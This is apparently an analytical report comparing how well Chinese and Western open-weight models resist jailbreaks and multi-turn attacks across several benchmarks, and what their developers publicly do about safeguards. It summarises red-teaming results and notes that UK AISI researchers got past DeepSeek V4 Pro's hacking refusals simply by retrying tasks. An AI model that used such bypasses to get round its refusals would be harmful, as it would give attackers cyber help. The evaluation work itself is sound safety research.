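GLM-4.5-Air did much worse than Qwen and Llama on AIR-Bench but much better than both under Cisco's multi-turn attacks. The two tests used different Qwen and Llama models, so the rankings are not strictly comparable, but they suggest that recognising forbidden requests and resisting a persistent attacker are partly separate skills. GLM-4.5-Air may refuse too narrow a range of requests but keep to its refusals fairly well under repeated pressure.

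### Newer models in 2026

Nvidia's largest recent open-weight model, Nemotron-3 Ultra, has done especially well in F5 Labs' monthly *CASI and ARS Leaderboards* (2026), which include an index of resistance to jailbreaks and similar attacks. Higher scores mean more resistance. F5 publishes only the top ten each month, so a dash in the table can mean a model missed the top ten or F5 had not tested it. GLM-5.2's score comes from F5's *Adversarial Tales* (2026).

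| Model | April | May | June | July | August |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-3 Ultra (Nvidia) | – | – | – | 83.68 | 94.65 |
| Qwen3.5-397B (Alibaba) | – | 92.37 | 77.58 | 81.13 | 93.18 |
| MiniMax M2.5 (MiniMax) | 86.44 | – | – | – | – |
| gpt-oss-120b (OpenAI) | 75.78 | – | 64.33 | – | – |
| GLM-5.2 (Z.ai) | – | – | – | 46.58 | – |

Qwen3.5-397B lost 15 points between May and June and had regained them by August. Alibaba can't alter weights that people have already downloaded, so the changes probably came from F5's updates to its attacks or from how F5 ran the model. Scores from different months are therefore not comparable. When scored in the same month, Nemotron-3 Ultra and Qwen3.5-397B were close, and both were far ahead of GLM-5.2. MiniMax and Qwen also each scored above gpt-oss-120b in the months when they appeared alongside it.

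GLM-5.2's low score from F5 seems inconsistent with CAISI's finding that it was moderately robust to public jailbreaks. Some of the difference may arise because CAISI's finding covered hacking and biology, while F5 counts a wider range of harmful and policy-breaking content. The two evaluations also used different attacks, and Z.ai may have trained GLM-5.2 to resist familiar jailbreaks without making it robust to newer ones.

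In its *Adversarial Tales* article, F5 also describes other researchers' tests of a single-message jailbreak on 26 models from nine providers. The Chinese Qwen and American Llama families were the least resistant, with attacks succeeding 91% of the time against each. Large Qwen models nevertheless do well on F5's broader index.

The leading open-weight models were nearly level in August on F5 Labs' separate score for attacks on AI agents, with gpt-oss-120b at 86.27, Phi-4 at 86.14 and Qwen3.5-397B at 84.69. F5, which sells security testing, doesn't give error margins with these rankings, so differences of a point or two mean little.

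MLCommons, an industry group that develops AI benchmarks, measured how much attacks worsen a model's behaviour. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) defines a "resilience gap" as

$$\text{gap} = \text{unsafe rate under attack} - \text{unsafe rate without attack}$$

Across all the systems tested, the rate of unsafe answers rose from 11.08% without an attack to 18.65% under attack, a gap of 7.57 points. The gap was only 3.3 points for gpt-oss-120b. It was negative for Google's Gemma 4 31B, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.6, which gave fewer unsafe answers under attack.

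A negative gap doesn't mean that a model is safe. A model that gives many unsafe answers to ordinary requests has less room to get worse under attack, and a familiar jailbreak may make a model more likely to refuse, as may have happened with GLM-4.7. MLCommons also averaged over its attacks, while FAR.AI's three attacks nearly always worked on the preview of DeepSeek V4 Pro. On MLCommons's average, one Western model and two Chinese ones held up equally well.

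In the *K2-Horizon* comparison, the Institute of Foundation Models, part of a university in Abu Dhabi, tested its own model, K2-Horizon, and three Chinese models. GLM-5.2 fully refused 71.6% of the 194 openly malicious requests, Kimi K3 69.6%, DeepSeek V4 Flash 58.8% and K2-Horizon 58.2%. DeepSeek V4 Flash fully refused only one more request than K2-Horizon.

GLM-5.2 refused one of the 57 harmless tasks in *K2-Horizon* and the other three models refused none, so over-refusal does not explain the order. The institute had no reason to publish an unflattering comparison unless it believed the result. This is only one test, but it shows that a developer outside China can release an open-weight model that refuses no more than the Chinese ones.

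### Hacking tasks

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found few refusals when it tested leading open-weight models on hacking in July 2026. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* tested GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro on 70 short tasks and several longer simulated attacks. AISI reports that safeguards left its evaluations of recent open-weight models "largely unimpeded".

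DeepSeek V4 Pro occasionally refused short tasks, mostly in reverse engineering (working out how a program functions without its source code). The researchers got past these refusals by retrying the same task a few times, so the refusals gave little protection.

UK AISI chose the two models because each may have been the most capable open-weight model at hacking when it came out. Both were Chinese, and the published results include no Western open-weight model, so they can't show that an American one would have refused more. Simulated tests also differ from openly criminal requests, which GLM-5.2 usually refused when CAISI sent them in single messages.

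The results matter more because the models were capable and cheap to run. UK AISI estimated that they trailed the best closed models in hacking by four to seven months, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025. One long simulated attack cost about $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro at advertised prices, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5, though DeepSeek did not get as far as the other two.

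At the same refusal rate, a more capable model gives an attacker more help. Chinese open-weight models can therefore pose a greater hacking risk than weaker Western models, even where their safeguards are no worse.

### Country or developer

Country is a weak predictor of how robust an open-weight model is. In Cisco's test, the share of the variation in multi-turn success rates that the split between Chinese and Western models accounts for is

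$$\frac{3(71.4-64.2)^2+5(59.9-64.2)^2}{\sum_{i=1}^{8}(x_i-64.2)^2}\approx\frac{248}{4482}\approx 0.06$$

where $x_i$ is each model's rate and 64.2% is the average of all eight. Eight models are too few for a precise estimate, but knowing only a model's country would have helped very little in predicting its score.

The developer seems to be a better guide to how well a model's safeguards hold than the country it comes from. DeepSeek did worse than OpenAI's open-weight models in both CAISI's and Cisco's tests. Gemma did well in Cisco's test, in the MLCommons benchmark and against models of similar size in *JailBound*. Mistral did poorly in two of those tests, but the models tested were from 2024 and early 2025, so the results may not apply to its current ones.

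Cisco's two groups also roughly match what developers wrote about safety. Chang and colleagues found no acknowledgement of safety or security in the technical reports of Alibaba, DeepSeek and Mistral, which all had models in the weaker group. Google, OpenAI and Microsoft described steps to make malicious fine-tuning less likely, and Z.ai reported safety tests. Their models were all in the stronger group. Meta was the exception because it also described such steps, but Llama did badly. The match is suggestive, but a developer can write about safety without achieving it, and Gemma may be in the stronger group more because of its size.

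A developer's name is still not enough to choose a model by, because models from the same developer can differ greatly. F5's results for Qwen3.5 range from below 2 to above 92. Cisco tested only one model from each developer, so its results can't show this variation. Alibaba's large models do well on AIR-Bench and F5's index, but its Qwen3-32B failed in most of Cisco's conversations. Z.ai's record is just as uneven, since GLM-5.2 leads the *K2-Horizon* comparison but does badly on F5's index.

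Among recent models, Nemotron-3 Ultra, Gemma 4 31B and the largest Qwen3.5 have some of the better results against common jailbreaks. gpt-oss has also held up well in several tests, but it refuses more harmless requests. No shared test covers all four models under both adaptive and multi-turn attacks, so it is unclear how they rank. DeepSeek V4 Pro does well on the MLCommons average but has failed badly against attacks chosen to beat it.

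## What the developers visibly invest in safeguards

If a model's developer is a better guide to its safeguards than its country, it helps to know what each developer does about them. Outsiders can't see much of this work, such as how much computing power Alibaba uses for refusal training or how many people at Moonshot work on it. They can see whether a developer publishes safety results with a model, arranges outside testing, releases filter models, removes dangerous training data, releases weights in stages, publishes a safety framework and fixes known jailbreaks. A safety framework is a company-wide document that sets out which dangerous abilities the developer tests for and what it will do if a model has them. This section doesn't count tests that CAISI or FAR.AI run on their own initiative, because the developer didn't arrange them.

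### Measures by developer

*The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026) lists such measures by five Chinese companies, all taken since August 2026. One of the companies is Tencent, which runs WeChat and makes the Hy family of models. It released its latest Hy model, Hy4, with an 81-page system card, a document that describes a model and how the developer tested it. According to Thorbecke, Tencent was the first major Chinese AI company to include independent evaluations of severe risks in such a card. Tencent also limited the cybersecurity material in Hy4's training data, according to *Tencent launches Hy4 model to boost visual reasoning, AI safety* (Chang, 2026).

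The table also uses the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades companies on their safety practices and found no published framework at DeepSeek, Alibaba or Z.ai. The index covers evidence up to 3 June 2026.

| Developer | Measure | What is visible | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Outside testing | Commissioned assessment of V4 Pro 0813 | Concordia AI |
| DeepSeek | Safety framework | None by June 2026 | Future of Life Institute |
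| DeepSeek | Safety framework | Risk management policy, 3 December 2026 | 刘 |
| DeepSeek | Known jailbreaks fixed | Not in one case: a public jailbreak for V3.2 still worked on the V4 Pro preview | FAR.AI |
| Alibaba | Filter model | Qwen3Guard, September 2025 | Alibaba's own release |
| Alibaba | Data removed | Hacking material filtered for Qwen4-Max, on weak evidence | Techkoll |
| Alibaba | Restricted release | Weights of Qwen4-Max kept closed | Stan |
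| Alibaba | Safety framework | None by June 2026 | Future of Life Institute |
| Moonshot | Safety results | In-house attack tests of K2 | *Kimi K2 Technical Report* |
| Moonshot | Data removed | Hacking material cut from K3.1 Pro's later training | Moonshot AI |
| Z.ai | Safety results | None of its own on safeguards for GLM-5.2 | CAISI |
| Z.ai | Staged release | Weights of GLM-5.3 held back for two weeks | Axios |
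| Z.ai | Safety framework | None by June 2026 | Future of Life Institute |
| Tencent | Safety results | System card for Hy4 | Thorbecke |
| Tencent | Outside testing | Independent evaluations in the same card | Thorbecke |
| Tencent | Data removed | Less cybersecurity material in Hy4's training | Chang of Digitimes |

The table has no row for MiniMax because Thorbecke mentions no safeguard measure by the company and the Future of Life Institute did not grade it. MiniMax may do more than the public record shows.

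Some of these measures require more of a developer than others. Qwen3Guard is a working product that any host can install, whereas publishing a framework commits the developer to future conduct. DeepSeek's policy is too new for anyone to know whether the company follows it. Removing training data also makes a model somewhat less useful to defenders, which Tencent tried to limit by training Hy4 on defensive security data.

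Jailbreak fixes are the hardest measure to observe. A developer can train a new model against an old attack without announcing it, so an outsider has to run the same jailbreak on successive releases to detect the change. FAR.AI's test of V4 Pro came close to this. GLM-4.7's good results against familiar role-play jailbreaks may reflect such training, but Tong and colleagues did not test an earlier GLM for comparison.

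### How often safety results come with a model

SemiAnalysis, a technology research firm in California, tried to count how often Chinese developers publish safety results. It reviewed 857 models released between 2021 and 15 September 2026 by nine companies: Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai, MiniMax and StepFun. The results below come from China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026), which summarises a Reuters report on the count.

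| Disclosure | Releases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Safety result tied to the specific model | 31 | 3.6% |
| Of these, available at or before launch | 9 | 1.1% |
| No safety disclosure found | 813 | 94.9% |

The remaining 13 releases presumably had some safety disclosure but no result that SemiAnalysis could match to the model. China Economic Review gives combined totals for the nine companies, so its figures can't be used to rank them. One or two companies may account for most of the 31 results.

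The share depends heavily on what counts as a release. The nine companies averaged about 95 releases each, far more than the number of flagship models any of them has had, so SemiAnalysis must have counted many variants separately. Qwen3 alone came in eight sizes. If Alibaba had published a safety result for only the largest, its share for that generation would be one in eight, even though it had reported on its most capable model.

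A rough correction shows how much this could matter. Suppose that each generation of models had five variants on average and that the 31 results all belonged to different generations. The share of generations with a result would then be

$$\frac{31}{857/5} \approx 18\%$$

The figure of five variants per generation is only an example, and the true average may be higher. But it would have to be about 14 for half of the generations to have a published result. Counting variants can explain why the share is as low as 3.6%, but developers probably still don't publish results routinely.

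Variants are also worth counting because F5's scores for Qwen3.5 varied greatly with model size. A safety result for the flagship is therefore weak evidence about the small model that someone might run on a laptop.

The count would miss any private testing, and nobody could match the grades that the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology publishes without model names to specific releases. The 813 releases without a disclosure are therefore much weaker evidence of what developers tested than of what users can learn. The figures also do not show that Chinese developers publish less than others, because SemiAnalysis did not count American or European releases in the same way.

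The timing matters more for open-weight models than for closed ones, because a developer can't recall weights that people have downloaded. Of the 31 results, 22 came out only after launch. The assessment DeepSeek commissioned appeared on 26 November, 15 weeks after the release of V4 Pro 0813. People choosing a model could then use it, but it came too late to affect the decision to release those weights.

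When Tencent launched Hy4 on 4 November, it said it would release the weights and system cards "in the coming days" (Tencent, 2026). On that schedule, the card would come after the launch and so fall short of SemiAnalysis's standard, but it would arrive at about the same time as the weights.

Thorbecke thinks the low rate of disclosure is changing, and the recent measures support that. But a cumulative count would barely show the change, because adding results for Hy4, K3.1 Pro and V4 Pro 0813 would raise the share only to about 4%. A quarterly count would show much better whether publication has become normal.

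### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's Summer 2026 index is broader than SemiAnalysis's work and includes Western companies. The institute collected evidence on nine companies, using 37 indicators in six areas. Most of the evidence came from public documents, such as system cards, research papers and benchmark results. The institute also sent each company a 35-question survey. Z.ai was the only Chinese company to reply. Alibaba and DeepSeek did not, and neither did xAI or Mistral.

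Seven experts then graded the companies from A to F, each in the areas they knew best. They graded against absolute standards and chose how much weight to give each indicator. The institute converted the grades to numbers, with 4.3 for an A+ and 0 for an F, averaged them within each area, and then averaged the six areas.

| Company | Score | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing |
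|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | F | C- | D- | F | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D |
| xAI | 0.65 | D- | F | D | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | D- | F | F | F | D- |
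| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F | F | F | F | D- |

The scores for Z.ai and Alibaba are effectively a tie. If five experts graded an area and one of them raised a single grade by one step, from D to D+, the company's overall score would rise by

$$\frac{0.3}{5 \times 6} = 0.01$$

which is the whole gap between the two. The gap between either of them and DeepSeek is about 40 times as large.

Only part of the index concerns misuse safeguards. The most relevant area is current harms, which includes four sets of safety benchmarks, among them AIR-Bench, and whether a company stops users from fine-tuning its safeguards away. Z.ai and Alibaba each got a C- there, above Meta's D-. But the area also covers watermarking, privacy and military use, so the grade doesn't measure refusals alone. The Chinese companies fell furthest behind in risk assessment, which all three failed. That area covers tests for dangerous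 abilities, trials of how much a model helps people cause harm, and outside testing before release.

According to the Future of Life Institute, Z.ai was more transparent than its Chinese peers and had some arrangements for responding to incidents. Alibaba divides safety work between the Qwen team, which handles the model, and a separate security team. The institute listed no progress for DeepSeek, whose grade fell from D in the winter 2025 edition to F. Z.ai's grade fell from D to D-. The institute added two indicators and one expert between editions, so these small declines may not reflect worse conduct.

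The index predates most of the measures in the first table, including the staged release of GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek's assessment and risk policy. An edition that counted them might give higher grades for risk assessment and frameworks. Moonshot and MiniMax have no score. The institute chose companies partly by their models' April 2026 position on Arena, a public ranking, and wanted at least one each from North America, Europe and Asia.

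#### Disclosure and state regulation

One objection is that companies earn much of their score through voluntary disclosure, which matters less where the state regulates them directly. A Chinese company that answers to a regulator may have less need to explain itself to the public than an American company, which may publish a framework because little else binds it. Some indicators do fit Western companies better. Five of the ten indicators on information sharing record whether a company joined a voluntary scheme, endorsed a public statement or answered the institute's own survey. One of the schemes belongs to the G7, which doesn't include China.

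The institute tried to allow for this by giving the experts a summary of China's laws, standards and policy guidance for each area, so that they could judge Chinese companies in their own setting. One of the seven experts, Yi Zeng, heads the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance. The institute that convened the panel also writes that the ratings of Z.ai, Alibaba and DeepSeek largely reflect "the Chinese regulatory environment rather than independent safety leadership". If so, the three companies would have scored lower had the panel ignored regulation.

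The panel went further and criticised the companies for relying on regulation at all, calling complete deference to government guidance on highly advanced systems "complete passivity". This is harsher than the evidence on misuse warrants, since a company that follows a strict, well-enforced rule may protect people as well as one that writes its own, provided the rule covers the right risks. China's existing rules for generative AI focus on services and the content they may produce, so they do little about a copy of a model that someone runs privately abroad. According to Thorbecke, officials have only recently announced plans for a broader law covering the full life cycle of AI systems.

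The objection is stronger if the index is taken as a measure of total effort. The institute acknowledges that it can't easily tell poor disclosure from poor practice or verify what companies say about themselves. A company that tests thoroughly but reports only to a regulator would score badly. The index is still a reasonable measure of visible effort, and its results don't simply follow nationality. Mistral, which operates under European law, came last, and xAI scored below both Z.ai and Alibaba.

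### Visible effort and measured robustness

MiniMax doesn't fit the idea that the developers that do most in public to show their safeguards are also the hardest to jailbreak. It has the least visible record of the five main developers, yet its M2.5 did well on C-SafeQA, and its earlier M2 did well in a test by Holistic AI, a company that sells tools for managing AI risk. According to TechRepublic's *The Chinese AI Surge*, M2 with reasoning switched on resisted 100% of jailbreaks in that test, as did Claude, while DeepSeek's model resisted 87% and Kimi K2 42%.

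The table sets each developer's public measures beside some of its most informative attack results.

| Developer | Index score | Visible measures | Robustness under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z.ai | 0.88 | Staged release | GLM-5.2 complied with few of CAISI's hacking requests; Fasano and colleagues' attacks on GLM-5.3 worked 64–100% of the time |
| Alibaba | 0.87 | Filter model, closed flagship | Qwen3.5 answered 11.7% of Yang and colleagues' disguised prompts unsafely, the lowest of four models |
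| DeepSeek | 0.47 | Commissioned assessment, risk policy | FAR.AI's attacks on the V4 Pro preview worked 98–100% of the time |
| Moonshot | Not graded | Hacking material removed | Up to 99.4% of FAR.AI's requests to K3.1 Pro succeeded with one jailbreak |
| MiniMax | Not graded | None in the first table | M2.5 answered 13.7% of Yang and colleagues' disguised prompts unsafely, second-lowest of four |

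The robustness column mixes different tests, so it can't support a precise ranking. FAR.AI looked for attacks that work, while Yang and colleagues averaged results across many ways of disguising requests. Nobody seems to have published an attack like FAR.AI's on MiniMax's M2.5, so MiniMax's good results may partly reflect the lack of a determined attacker.

The clearest evidence comes from K3.1 Pro, GLM-5.3 and V4 Pro 0813, because each developer took a visible step on safeguards and outsiders published attack results. The trained refusals did not hold up well in any of the three models. The best attacks on K3.1 Pro and GLM-5.3 almost always succeeded, and adaptive jailbreaks sharply lowered V4 Pro 0813's safety scores.

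This is partly to be expected, because data removal, staged releases and filter models do not act on a downloaded model's refusals. An outside assessment finds weaknesses, but the developer still has to fix them. Of the seven kinds of measure, fixing known jailbreaks should affect the attack success rate of downloaded weights most directly, but it has the least public evidence.

#### A comparison across seven developers

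The five Chinese developers are too few for a statistical test, and only three have an index score. Cisco's 2025 test of open-weight models allows a broader comparison, because seven of its eight developers also appear in the index. Ranked from highest index score to lowest, they are OpenAI, Google, Meta, Z.ai, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Mistral. Ranked from lowest multi-turn attack success rate to highest, they are Google, OpenAI, Z.ai, DeepSeek, Alibaba, Meta and Mistral.

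Spearman's rank correlation compares two such orders. It is 1 if they match exactly, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one reverses the other. With $d_i$ as the difference between developer $i$'s two ranks,

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)} = 1 - \frac{6 \times 16}{7 \times 48} \approx 0.71$$

The correlation is fairly strong, but two unrelated rankings of seven developers would match or oppose each other at least this closely about 9% of the time. It also depends mostly on OpenAI and Google, which are near the top of both lists. Without them, it falls to 0.3. Google's place is also doubtful because Cisco tested only the smallest Gemma 3 model.

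Meta is the main exception. It scored well above the Chinese companies on the index, but in Cisco's tests, multi-turn attacks succeeded against Llama 3.3 more often than against any of the three Chinese models. However, the institute graded the companies in June 2026, while Cisco tested models released between July 2024 and August 2025, so Meta's score may reflect work it did after Llama 3.3 came out.

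The order is different on AIR-Bench, with Qwen first, then Llama, GLM and DeepSeek. AIR-Bench can't serve as an independent check on the index, because it is one of the index's indicators. Leaving out the whole current harms area would have little effect on the order of these four companies, with Meta scoring about 1.4, Z.ai and Alibaba about 0.7 each, and DeepSeek about 0.4. These scores are estimates, because the institute publishes the results for each area as letter grades.

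A company-level score also misses differences between a developer's own models. Holistic AI tested two Alibaba models with 32 billion parameters. Qwen3 VL, which also handles images, resisted 84% of jailbreaks, and QwQ, a reasoning model, resisted 32%, though both would share Alibaba's index score.

Repeated tests of every developer's models would make the comparison fairer. On 1 December 2026, the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis launched an index that could provide them. According to its *Toward a safer future* (2026), the index combines four public tests with a new one that tries to break a model's refusals with common jailbreak techniques. The index gives more weight to how often a model refuses harmful requests, but it also counts how often the model answers harmless ones of the same type, so a model that refuses everything can't come first.

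The index covers only harms that almost everyone condemns and that have no legitimate use, so it avoids the disputes over political content and dual-use work that complicate other tests. Like CAISI, Artificial Analysis runs open-weight models without safety classifiers but tests closed models through their developers' services. Its separate ranking of open-weight models is therefore better than the combined ranking for judging whether DeepSeek, Moonshot or Z.ai's efforts have strengthened the refusals trained into the weights.
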